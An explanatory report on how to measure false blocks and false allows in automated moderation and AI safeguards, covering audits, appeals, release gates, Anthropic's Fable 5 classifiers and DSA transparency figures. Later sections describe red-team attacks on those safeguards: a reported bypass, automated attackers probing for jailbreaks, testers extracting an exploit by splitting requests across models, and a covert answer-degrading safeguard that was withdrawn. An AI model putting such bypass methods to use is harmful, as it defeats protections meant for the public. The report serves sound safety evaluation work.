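Two days is long enough to notice a surge of false blocks but not to notice false allows. If the million cases in the earlier example arrived every day, a two-day release to 10% of traffic would cover 200,000 cases. The system would wrongly block about 1,000 of these and wrongly allow about ten. Many of the blocked users would complain, but the false allows might go unnoticed for months.

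### Decisions that hide their own errors

Blocking a case usually prevents anyone from learning whether it was legitimate. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates it with bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail until trial, nobody finds out whether the defendant would have come back to court.

Allowed cases reveal their outcomes, but often late. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat explains that cardholders could take up to two months to notice and dispute a fraudulent charge processed by the payments company Stripe. The latest payments Stripe could use to check a model released at the end of December were therefore from October. A new model trained by the same method a year later performed much worse, mainly because the first model had been blocking payments all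 year, so their outcomes were missing from the new data. Fraudsters had also changed their behaviour, but not enough to explain the drop.

Stripe's solution was to let through a small random share of the payments it would have blocked. Manapat gives an invented example with a million payments, of which 100,000 score high enough to block. The company lets 5% of these through, and 4,000 of the 5,000 turn out to be fraudulent. Each payment let through represents 20 high-scoring payments, so the company can estimate that 80,000 of the 100,000 are fraudulent and 20,000 are legitimate. Among the 900,000 low-scoring payments, 10,000 are fraudulent. The blocking rule therefore allows 10,000 of the 90,000 fraudulent payments, a false-allow rate of 11%, and blocks 20,000 of the 910,000 legitimate ones, a false-block rate of 2.2%.

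The company pays for the fraud it lets through this way. To reduce the cost, Manapat suggests releasing more payments near the threshold, where the outcome is least certain, and perhaps one in 1,000 or 10,000 at the highest scores. In a high-risk category, such as requests for help with a weapon, no blocked request should be answered just to find out what the user does next. People have to judge a sample of those cases from the available evidence instead.

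### Why appeals misstate false blocks

Appeals can provide labels for blocked cases without a separate audit, but only for the people who appeal. American health insurers provide a rare chance to compare appeals with a random audit. In Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the US health programme for older people, doctors often need the insurer's approval before treatment. People and software both contribute to these decisions, but appeals also leave some blocked cases unlabelled when decisions are fully automatic.

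The health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) randomly sampled 250 treatment requests that 15 large insurers had denied in one week of June 2019. According to its report, *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*, 13% of the denied requests met the coverage rules. The 2019 appeal figures come from *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health-policy organisation KFF.

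| Measure, 2019 | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of denials that went to appeal | 7.5% |
| Share of appeals that succeeded at least partly | over 80% |
| Share of all denials reversed on appeal | about 6% |
| Share of denials in the random sample that met the rules | 13% |

Most appeals succeeded, but appeals reversed only a small share of all denials, so the two rates would give very different estimates of how many denials were wrong. If the sample is representative, appeals corrected at most about half of the wrong denials. Some successful appeals may not have corrected an error, because the first request lacked a document that the doctor later supplied.

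Even the 13% is a share of denials, not of legitimate requests, so it isn't a false-block rate. Insurers denied 7.7% of requests in 2024. If 13% of those denials were wrong and every approval was right, the false-block rate was about 1%.

Appeal success rates are no better for comparing categories, because patients contest some kinds of denial more often than others. In KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026), appeals succeeded for 95% of contested nursing-home denials but only 36% of contested denials for long-term care hospitals. Patients contested 18% of the nursing-home denials and 36% of the long-term care hospital denials, so the shares of all denials reversed were much closer, at 17% and 13%. KFF also suggests that insurers may concede appeals to avoid a hearing before an independent reviewer, because losing there would lower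 their public quality rating.

*Workers Denied* (O'Rourke, 2025) describes a better model, the US Department of Labor's audit of denied unemployment claims. The department reviews a random sample of each state's denials, at least 150 a year for each of three kinds. Besides reading the file, investigators interview people and collect new evidence. Over ten years, between 9% and 19% of denials were improper. The department also publishes a rate that excludes errors the state or an appeal had already corrected.

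The audit also shows where errors are concentrated. In 2023, 11.3% of denials for insufficient earnings were improper. In about 7% of all denials for insufficient earnings, the state had recalculated the worker's earnings without considering an alternative period, and 56% of those were improper. They accounted for more than a third of the improper denials for insufficient earnings.

### What a random audit finds

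False allows are harder to audit because nobody appeals against being allowed. User reports help only a little. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) found that confirmed reports on Pinterest correlated only weakly with the share of views that went to violating content.

In the million-case example, the system allows 994,055 cases, of which 50 are violating. A random audit of 10,000 allowed cases finds, on average,

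10,000 × 50 ÷ 994,055 = 0.5 violating cases

About 60% of such audits find no false allows. By the rule of three, an audit that finds none is compatible with as many as 298. Since the system blocked 950 violating cases, 298 false allows would mean a false-allow rate of 24%, nearly five times the true 5%. False blocks are much easier to find, because a random sample of 300 blocked cases would contain about 252 legitimate ones.

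Auditors can find more false allows by sampling more heavily from cases where the system's score is doubtful. Suppose 20,000 of the allowed cases scored just below the blocking threshold, and these include 40 of the 50 violations. The auditors check 5,000 of these cases and 5,000 of the rest.

| Score | Allowed cases | Violating | Audited | Cases each one represents | Violations found, on average |
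|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful | 20,000 | 40 | 5,000 | 4 | 10 |
| Low | 974,055 | 10 | 5,000 | 195 | 0.05 |

The audit now finds about 20 times as many violations. Counting them directly would exaggerate the problem, so the auditors multiply each one by the number of cases it represents:

10 × 4 + 0.051 × 195 ≈ 50

The estimate is right on average, and its standard error falls from about 70 cases to 45. But about 95% of these audits find no violations in the low-scoring group, and that result is compatible with as many as 584 violations there. An attack that reliably gets a low score would be in this group, so auditors should keep sampling the group and also look for such attacks by other means.

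Pinterest uses this method every day. An item's chance of selection depends on its views multiplied by a risk score, and a small added constant gives even the safest-looking items a chance. Across three policy areas, using the score raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11. But giving the score too much weight can make the estimate less precise. When Dobi and colleagues raised the score to the fourth power in a simulation, the confidence interval became almost three times as wide as with the plain score.

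An AI model labels Pinterest's samples. Like the graders described earlier, it can raise more false alarms than there are real violations, so Pinterest has people check a random share of the labels.

### Deng's rule for fraud: automate only on fresh evidence

Deng's framework, published in August 2026, turns these audits into a continuing gate. Two score thresholds divide payments into those the system approves, those it blocks and those it sends to analysts. The framework limits both the share of approved payments that are fraudulent and, separately, the share of blocked payments that are legitimate.

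In each period, such as a day, the procedure has seven steps:

1. Select payments for audit at random, each with the same known probability.
2. Use only the audited payments whose true outcome has had time to arrive.
3. For each candidate threshold, count the audits and errors in a time window chosen beforehand, and calculate the evidence's average age.
4. Calculate an upper bound on the error rate, add an allowance for age, and accept the threshold only if the total is within the limit.
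5. Use the accepted thresholds that automate the most payments. If no threshold for an action passes, switch that action off.
6. If the approve and block regions overlap, keep automatic approval and switch off automatic blocking for that period.
7. Send all other payments to analysts, and count audits of automated payments as part of their workload.

The test in step 4 is

upper bound + (assumed maximum rise in risk per period × average age) ≤ limit

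A longer window contains more audits, which lowers the upper bound, but it also makes the evidence older.

Deng gives an example from one day of online payments. The 6,643 usable audits contained 85 errors and were 15.2 days old on average. The upper bound was 1.906%, just below the 2% limit. With no allowance for the audits' age, the system could approve payments that scored up to 0.0373. It approved 2,777 of the day's 3,267 payments and left 490 to analysts, who also audited 308 of the approved ones. This threshold would have failed if risk had been assumed to rise by more than about 0.006 percentage points a day.

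### Why past audits need an assumption

Deng also proves that every procedure needs an assumption about how fast risk changes. Suppose two worlds have identical scores and audit results so far. The payments that the system is about to approve are all legitimate in the first world, but all fraudulent in the second because criminals found a new method this morning. The outcomes that would distinguish the worlds have not arrived yet, so any procedure must make the same decision in both. If it approves the payments, its error rate is zero in the first world and 100% in the second. More audits of past payments would not help. Ruling out the second world requires assuming a limit on how much risk can have risen since the audited payments.

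That assumption has a large effect. In a simulation where the true risk was slightly over the limit, the procedure wrongly approved automation up to 4% of the time with the correct allowance, 61% with half of it, and almost 100% with none. Deng could not estimate the allowance from past data. The audits were so sparse that the historical upper bounds on the rise in risk were typically 8 to 16 times the risk limit itself. The category's owner therefore has to set the allowance by judgment before seeing the audit errors, and should put it in writing.

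### Results on three datasets

Deng tested the procedure on three public datasets in chronological order. In the main test, outcomes arrived three periods late, and Deng set the assumed rise in risk to zero.

| Data | Automated cases audited | Decided automatically | Total reviewed by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online payments (IEEE-CIS) | 10% | 84.4% | 24.1% |
| Card payments (ULB-Worldline) | 20% | 67.4% | 46.0% |
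| Bitcoin transactions (Elliptic++) | 30% | 81.3% | 43.1% |

The last two columns add up to more than 100% because people also audit some automated cases. For online payments, analysts decided 15.6% of cases and audited a tenth of the other 84.4%.

Auditing too few decisions increases analysts' workload because the system can't prove that automation is safe, so more cases stay with them. Auditing too many also increases it because the audits take up their time. In a separate comparison on online payments, people reviewed 27.0% of cases when the audit rate was 5%, 23.2% at 10%, 29.5% at 20% and 37.6% at 30%. Averages also don't show peaks in workload. For card payments, every case went to analysts in at least one period in 20.

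The automation rates assume that risk never rises. If the owner instead allows for a rise of 2.5% of the limit per period, automation falls to 5.4% for both online payments and card payments, and to 59.5% for Bitcoin transactions. At 10% per period, automation stops on all three. The datasets contain no real audits or analysts' decisions, so Deng simulated audits by drawing them at random from cases with known outcomes and imposing the delay.

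The results also don't show that fresh evidence reduced harm. A threshold that was never updated needed less review on two of the three datasets and exceeded the limits about as often as an updated one. Fresh evidence would help when risk rises sharply, but that is also when a wrong assumption does the most damage.

The choice of denominator matters here too. In the online payments data, about 1.4% of approved payments were fraudulent, within the 2% limit. But fraud made up only 3.7% of all payments, so the system approved roughly three in ten of the fraudulent ones. Deng had expected the largest allowance to stop automation on a fourth dataset, of synthetic bank-account applications, but the system still decided 99.2% of cases. Only 1.3% of those applications were fraudulent, so approving every one would have met the 2% limit. An organisation that wants to catch most violations has to limit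 the false-allow rate as well.

### When to return a category to people

Teams should write the conditions for withdrawing automation into the release gate before launch, because once the system is live, they have reasons to explain away bad results.

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The upper bound from recent audits exceeds a limit | People take over that action, allowing or blocking |
| Recent audits are too few to calculate a useful bound | The same, even if no error has appeared |
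| The model, a threshold or the policy text changes | The approved version stays in use until the new one passes |
| A hosted model changes without notice | People decide until the category passes again |
| Auditors confirm a false allow in a high-risk category | Automatic allowing stops at once, and the investigation follows |

In ordinary categories, checking the measurement before acting on a sudden rise is reasonable. When Pinterest's weekly figure moves by more than the audit's normal uncertainty, the software alerts an employee. The team relabels the same items and sends those that most affect the estimate to policy experts, in case the labeller has changed rather than the content. In a high-risk category, waiting for that check could allow more harm.

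Returning a category of decisions to people works only if they have time for it. The discussion platform described earlier has staff for 2,000 reviews a day but automatically blocks 15,000 spam posts, so it couldn't hand spam back to them. It would need an earlier approved version to fall back on, or a decision about which posts to hold. The team should rehearse its fallback plan, because there is little experience elsewhere to learn from. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of AI in medicine, found limited direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire models in routine use.

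## Open a blocked category in steps: the safeguards of Claude Fable 5

When a category fails its gate, the organisation can release the product without that category and open it later. Anthropic did this with Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026. Classifiers check every request to the model. If one detects a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user sees a notice. At launch, Anthropic diverted most requests about biology and chemistry this way. Claude Mythos 5 is the same model with some safeguards lifted, and at first only a small group of organisations that defend critical software could use it.

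Diverting requests to Opus is a mild way to put a category out of scope, because the user still gets an answer. But it also sends harmful requests to Opus instead of refusing them, so Opus needs its own safeguards and tests.

Earlier Claude models blocked only a narrow set of requests about biological weapons. Anthropic was no longer sure this was enough, because well-resourced groups might seek the model's help and the model had become better at real scientific work. In one test, without special training for the task, it outperformed models built for work on proteins at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus shell used in gene therapy. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 concludes that the model cannot generally replace the rare experts needed to develop a new biological weapon. But the card says this conclusion is much less clear than it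 was for earlier models, and expects that the model could improve an expert team's chances.

The company could have delayed the model until it had a more precise classifier, which it estimated would take weeks or months. The blogger Zvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, defends the launch, arguing that users who disliked the diversions would otherwise have had only Opus. This is a good argument for releasing the model with a blocked category, but it doesn't justify keeping the category blocked once the company has a more precise classifier.

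### The safety margin

Anthropic set the classifiers to divert some requests that it knew were probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls these requests a "safety margin" and explains that a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. The margin was much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Anthropic later published the policy behind the cybersecurity margin. It sorts requests into four groups, two of which are "dual use", meaning useful to both attackers and defenders.

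| Group | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | block |
| High-risk dual use | authorised break-in tests, writing code that exploits a flaw | block until Anthropic can better identify trustworthy users |
| Low-risk dual use | finding flaws that other tools already find | allow many, but block a large share as a safety margin |
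| Benign | secure coding, debugging, responding to an attack | allow |

Classifiers make mistakes near the line between what they allow and what they block, so a margin that also blocks some harmless requests lets fewer harmful ones through. The margin also limits the damage from jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks get only slightly past the line, and with a wide margin the user gains only something that was probably harmless.

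The earlier cost calculation leads to the same policy. Without human review, if a false allow costs $1,000,000 and a false block costs $20, the threshold for blocking is 0.002%. If an answer from Opus reduces the cost of a false block to $2, the threshold falls to 0.0002%. A good substitute therefore justifies blocking more. No score is that precise, so the company has to decide which kinds of request to include in the margin.

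A wide margin does little to stop an attacker who can make a dangerous request look like ordinary work, because a classifier that blocked such requests would have to block ordinary work too.

The margin also complicates the counting of false blocks. A blocked request to find a well-known flaw is a false block that the company makes on purpose, so a test report should separate it from accidental ones. The policy also blocks general users from testing a client's defences, even if they are professionals with the client's permission. Those blocks count as correct, so the false-block rate could be zero while people who did nothing wrong are still blocked.

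### What "less than 5% of sessions" measures

At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Users soon complained that basic questions about cancer or security had triggered them. Business Insider's *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a reporter's test in which Claude switched to Opus after simple questions about types of cancer and how cancer misinformation spreads. An Anthropic executive told Fortune (2026) that the company was working to improve the safeguards, which might block some harmless requests at first.

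The 5% figure and the complaints are compatible, because the same diversions give very different rates with different denominators. Suppose users hold 10,000 sessions of 20 requests each. The classifiers divert 1,000 requests across 500 sessions, and 600 of the diverted requests are about biology. Users send 650 biology requests in total.

| Measure | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with a diversion | 500 ÷ 10,000 | 5% |
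| Requests diverted | 1,000 ÷ 200,000 | 0.5% |
| Biology requests diverted | 600 ÷ 650 | 92% |

The average user would rarely notice the safeguards, but a biologist would encounter them in almost every session. Anyone deciding whether the model is usable for biology needs the rate for biologists, which Anthropic did not publish.

None of the three is exactly a false-block rate, because some diversions are correct. The difference could be large in a category with many violating requests.

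The figure of 0.05% that has appeared in the press can't be applied to Fable 5 either. It matches a result that *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported for an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. In December 2025, a new set of classifiers ran silently on that model's real traffic and would have refused 0.05% of all queries. Those classifiers checked only for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while Fable 5's covered most of biology and chemistry and much of cybersecurity.

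### A safeguard that users could not see

Fable 5 also launched with a safeguard for requests about building advanced AI models. Anthropic worried that its model could speed up other developers whose safety measures might be weaker. The company planned to make the answers to these requests less effective without telling the user, instead of diverting the requests visibly. Zvi quotes the original system card's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

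*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage". Within two days of the launch, Anthropic apologised and announced that these requests would visibly go to Opus like the others. It rewrote that part of the system card on 11 June, and the new version does not give a share of traffic.

Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes Anthropic's explanation for using an invisible safeguard. Users can probe a visible safeguard to learn what triggers it, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible one can be narrower, and Anthropic expected it to cause very few false positives. The company called its choice to use an invisible safeguard "the wrong tradeoff".

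The technical reasoning for hiding a safeguard is sound. Every visible block gives an attacker information, and the usual remedy, blocking more widely, affects more legitimate users. But *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* points out that a hidden safeguard affects far more people than those who trigger it. Anyone who gets a weak answer about machine learning may suspect interference and has no way to check.

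A hidden safeguard also makes false blocks harder to measure. Users can't report or appeal a block they don't know about, so the company loses that evidence. The 0.03% estimate was the share of traffic affected, and outsiders could not have found out how many of those requests were legitimate. An organisation that used a hidden safeguard would need to audit a random sample of the affected requests and publish the results.

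### A reported bypass and a suspension

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had reported a way to bypass Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. The order barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including Anthropic's non-citizen staff, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

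The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though the company did not say how many more.

The 99% figure means a false-allow rate of under 1% for one known technique. It comes from rerunning cases that developers had just fixed, and such reruns provide little evidence about new attacks, so a release gate would need a separate test for those.

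Anthropic and the government initially disagreed about how serious the bypass was. Anthropic tested several less capable models and found that they could identify the same software flaws, and that every model it tried could produce the report's one exploit demonstration. It concluded that the bypass had reached only into the safety margin and exposed no dangerous ability unique to the new model. Anthropic was judging its own product, but it reports that the government's testing centre, CAISI, also considered the old and new safeguards extremely strong.

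If Anthropic's assessment is right, legitimate programmers now face more false blocks because of a bypass that gave attackers almost nothing. A false-allow rate alone can't show whether the extra blocks were worthwhile, because it counts a harmless answer to a borderline request and a working cyberattack as one error each. The dispute led Anthropic to propose a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks.

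### Reopening part of biology

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains how the company narrowed the biology block on 7 August. Staff rewrote the rules that define what the classifier should catch, describing harmless uses in detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. Staff then used the new rules to produce training data, retrained the classifier and tested it.

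In Anthropic's tests, the update reduced diversions of biology requests by about 85%. Users could now ask Fable 5 about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology, and health professionals could get more help with clinical work. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, and requests on those topics went to the newer Claude Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development.

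This follows the earlier advice to narrow a category that fails. Elementary health questions and virus research need different limits, and only the health questions were ready to open. In the example above, an 85% reduction would cut biology diversions from 600 to 90, or from 92% to 14% of biology requests, but a virologist might see no improvement.

The 85% figure also doesn't measure the change in false allows. Switching off the classifier for a random 85% of requests would reduce diversions just as much, and would let through about 85% of the dangerous requests it had been catching. Anthropic did check for this and reports that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but it gives no false-allow rate before or after the change. A gate for such a change needs an upper bound on the new classifier's false-allow rate, measured on weapons-related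 requests disguised as the questions that the update now permits.

Anthropic's later *Made with Fable 5.1* applies the same 85% improvement to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine, while the August announcement applied it to all biology diversions. The two claims are not the same if dual-use research makes up a large share of the diversions.

### From Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2

Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September with changes to the cybersecurity safeguards. Users of Claude Code could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session than before. Anthropic also describes this as 60% fewer false positives, but part of the reduction came from a policy change that lets Fable 5.1 search source code for security flaws. It still may not write exploits or search compiled programs, where attackers benefit more.

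Changing the policy and improving the classifier have different effects on the error rates. Suppose 40 of every 100 interventions stopped people from searching source code. Permitting those searches would remove 40% of the interventions even if the classifier became no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. A test report should therefore score the old and new systems under the same policy version and give the effect of the policy change separately.

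For this release, Anthropic did publish evidence about false allows in cybersecurity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports that the classifiers flagged every harmful example in its coverage test. A test with no misses is stronger evidence when it includes more independent examples. Anthropic kept a wider safety margin than for Opus 5 because Fable 5.1 was more capable.

Professionals whose work remains blocked can apply for verified access. Verification supplies evidence of who is asking and with whose permission, which might separate requests that a better text classifier would not. For example, a request to write an exploit looks the same whether it comes from a criminal or from a company testing its own network.

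Anthropic announced this step at launch but took months to open it. By September it had enrolled the first participants in its Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government. The program gives scientists Mythos 5.1 with biology safeguards designed for professional research and keeps the other safeguards in place. A separate Cyber Verification Program then covered only less capable models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, vetted organisations can now get Mythos 5.2 through the verification programmes, and security teams can apply for advanced cyber capabilities on Mythos 5.1 and other models.

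A verification programme can also make both kinds of error. It can admit an impostor, or a genuine scientist whose account somebody later steals, and it can turn away a qualified researcher with no recognised employer. In September, Mythos 5.1 was open only to a set of US organisations, so most of the world's biologists were still blocked whatever their qualifications. The programme needs its own release gate that measures how many false applications it accepts and how many genuine ones it rejects. Verified users also need continued monitoring because the check happens only once.

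Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes its current rules, which still divert requests involving offensive cybersecurity, a large share of dual-use biology and a narrow set of AI-development tasks. Users doing routine security work can expect frequent diversions. The classifiers also read files, search results and other material the model receives, so text the user never typed can trigger a block.

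Anthropic now charges for requests that its classifiers for biology, copying or AI development block before the model answers. The charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks, and Anthropic chose these categories because they had the lowest false-positive rates as of September. It doesn't publish the rates, so users can't estimate how often they will pay for requests blocked by mistake.

### Why persistent attackers need a different measure

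A false-allow rate is an average over a set of test cases. It is a reasonable measure for spam, where each message gets one try and most senders don't adapt, but it is less useful when an attacker wants one answer and can keep trying.

If each attempt has an independent chance *a* of getting through, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ

Detecting an attacker's attempts can matter as much as blocking them. With a false-allow rate of 1%, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of success. At 0.1%, the chance falls to 10%, but 1,000 attempts raise it back to 63%. If the company closes the account after ten blocked attempts, an attacker facing a 1% rate has about a 10% chance with each account.

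Real attempts are not independent, and their chance of success usually rises because an attacker learns from each block. Once a technique works, the attacker can reuse and share it. The system may then allow nearly every request from that attacker, even though it hasn't changed and its false-allow rate on a fixed test is still 1%.

For such categories, testers should measure how much work a successful attack takes and how much it gains. Anthropic takes this approach. It thinks it probably can't prevent every universal jailbreak, meaning a technique that unlocks a whole range of harmful answers. It aims to make any that remain slow and costly enough for staff to detect and stop them before anyone uses them widely. It also keeps all traffic to these models for 30 days, partly because some attacks are visible only across many requests. In September it began offering some business customers alternatives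 in which Anthropic does not hold the data.

Anthropic tests this with an automated attacker, another AI model that gets up to 400 calls to the protected model. The attacker learns when a safeguard has blocked it and can go back and try something else. A program then checks whether it achieved its goal, such as locking the files on a test machine. Fable 5.1 resisted these attacks about as well as Fable 5.

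Testers at Trajectory Labs, which also tested auto mode, attacked Fable 5.1 for about 74 hours with about 6,500 requests. They did not get a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, but in four sessions they got one with help from a weaker model. Anthropic found that its policy permitted each request to Fable 5.1 in those sessions when judged separately. A per-request false-allow rate would therefore include no errors from these sessions, so testers also need to judge what an attacker achieves over a whole task.

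### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic published its most detailed measurements of this kind in January 2026, before Fable 5 existed. Cunningham and colleagues compared four sets of classifiers designed to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They paid people to look for a single technique that would extract answers to eight dangerous questions. They counted a technique as a high-risk weakness if it produced answers to more than five of the questions and those answers were at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

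The old system checked requests and answers separately. Its replacement, an exchange classifier, read them together, which made it more robust but 50% more expensive to run. To reduce the cost, the next version used a small classifier to screen every exchange and sent only the suspicious ones to a larger classifier.

The final version screens traffic with a probe, a simple calculation on the model's internal signals that takes almost no compute. The system sends about 5.5% of traffic to an external classifier and combines the two scores. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores overlapped less with an external classifier's than two external classifiers' scores did with each other. This is useful because a second filter helps most when it doesn't miss the same cases as the first.

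| System | Attack queries | High-risk weaknesses | Weaknesses per 1,000 queries | Real traffic refused | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 695,000 | 13 | 0.01871 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.00885 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.00878 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.00505 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The final system had fewer weaknesses per query than the old one and refused less real traffic, though it refused more than the two intermediate systems. Its largest advantage over the old system was its lower cost.

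The final system refused about a third less than the old system in the table. The paper's introduction shows a larger fall, from 0.38% to 0.05%, because it compares the final system with an earlier one that Sharma and colleagues reported on in 2025. The refusals counted include correct ones.

The evidence for greater robustness is also weaker than it looks in the table. At the old system's rate, 198,000 queries would reveal 3.7 weaknesses on average, and one or none about 12% of the time, so the final system's lower count could be luck. The queries weren't independent either, because each attacker built on earlier attempts. An attacker who sends many similar queries lowers the measured rate without making the system safer. The systems also protected different Claude models across the rounds of testing, and the payments and questions changed between some rounds.

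Four techniques got the old system to answer all eight questions at the required level of detail, and the people who found them reported spending 27 hours on average. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. They found the one weakness after 30 hours, but no technique worked on all eight questions.

Whether testing finds a universal jailbreak depends on who is attacking. The paid testers found none for the two classifiers in sequence, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Similarly, Anthropic reports that over 1,000 hours of public testing produced no universal jailbreak for Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first test.

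According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI also uses two stages for some dangerous topics. A fast filter recognises the topic, and a check that takes more compute examines what the filter flags. OpenAI reports different measurements from Anthropic, however. The GPT-5.5 system card results described earlier show more clearly than Anthropic's diversion figures how much forbidden content the model produces, but they don't show how long a determined attacker would need to get past the safeguards.

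### Writing a gate for persistent attackers

A gate for this kind of category can limit the severity of the bypasses that testers find. Anthropic proposed a draft scale for cybersecurity, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It rates a jailbreak from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical) on the basis of four questions:

- How far does it take an attacker beyond the tools already available?
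- How many different kinds of attack does it work for?
- How much effort and skill does it take to turn it into a working attack?
- How easily can an attacker find or obtain it?

A jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing new is rated 0 regardless of the other answers, so a jailbreak's rating can change over time. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that reveals Log4Shell, a software flaw from 2021. The jailbreak would have been serious before anyone knew of the flaw, but it would be rated 0 today because every security scanner detects Log4Shell. Reviewers may raise a calculated rating if it seems to understate the danger, but they may not lower it.

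The scale makes disputes like the one in June easier to resolve, but it relies on judgment. A developer that rates jailbreaks of its own model has a reason to find that they add little, so an outside body should assign the ratings or at least check them.

A gate for exploit writing might require that three independent teams, including one of specialists with automated tools, each spend 300 hours attacking the complete system without finding a jailbreak rated 3 or higher. It should also require that the company's monitoring detect a minimum share of the attacks in progress, and limit the false-block rate for defensive work. The owner has to set the hours, the teams' qualifications and the rating rules before testing starts. If a team finds such a jailbreak after 290 hours, the system fails the gate, even if it blocked all the team's earlier requests.

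## Judge the error rates that platforms publish

Anthropic's figure of less than 5% of sessions was of little use to biologists because it was an average over all users. Social media platforms publish many more figures about their automated decisions, partly because EU law requires it, but most are just as hard to interpret. A reader needs to know which error a figure counts, which cases are in its denominator, which categories and languages it covers, and who decided the right answers.

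### What EU law requires

The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online services to report on their moderation at least once a year, including the accuracy and error rate of automated moderation, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. Very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must report at least every six months. The DSA also requires staff to supervise decisions on users' complaints.

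Platforms used to choose their own report formats. A common template took effect in July 2025, and the first reports to use it, covering the second half of 2025, appeared in February 2026. Platforms use it to report accuracy, precision and recall, which is the share of violating cases that the system catches. If the test cases resemble live traffic and none go to human review, the false-allow rate is one minus recall.

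According to the Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026), readers can now easily compare how many decisions platforms make in areas such as scams or the protection of minors. Very large platforms must report their error measures overall and for each of the EU's 24 official languages, but not for each of these areas, so the published figures can combine spam with terrorism. They can also leave out Arabic and Turkish, which many people in the EU speak, because neither is an official EU language.

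### How 99% precision can hide most violations

Suppose users upload 1,000,000 posts, 1,000 of which violate policy. One system removes only the most obvious violations, and another removes anything that looks suspicious.

| | Cautious system | Broad system |
|---|---|---|
| Violating posts removed | 198 | 900 |
| Legitimate posts removed | 2 | 100 |
| Precision | 99% | 90% |
| Accuracy | 99.92% | 99.98% |
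| False-allow rate | 80.2% | 10% |

The cautious system has 99% precision but misses four out of five violations. Precision is calculated only from removed posts, so the 802 violating posts that stay up have no effect on it. A platform that published only precision could improve its figure by removing fewer posts.

Facebook's public statements once had a similar gap. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had told Congress that the company removed 94% of the hate speech it found. In leaked documents, the company's researchers estimated that it removed less than 5% of all hate speech. Both figures could be true, because the first counts only the hate speech that the company found.

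### Figures from eight platforms

In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (May 2026), Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci examined the first reports that the eight largest social media platforms in the EU produced using the common template. They collected the error measures that each platform reported for its automated moderation.

The three measures together also imply what share of the test cases were violating, provided that they all describe the same cases:

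violating share = (1 − accuracy) ÷ [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision]

The formula's numerator is errors per case. Its denominator is errors per violating case, counting both misses and false blocks. The last column of the table applies this formula to the platforms' figures.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied violating share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | under 1% |
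| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | about 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | about 74% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | about 75% |
| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | about 1% |
| YouTube, advertisements | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% | about 59% |

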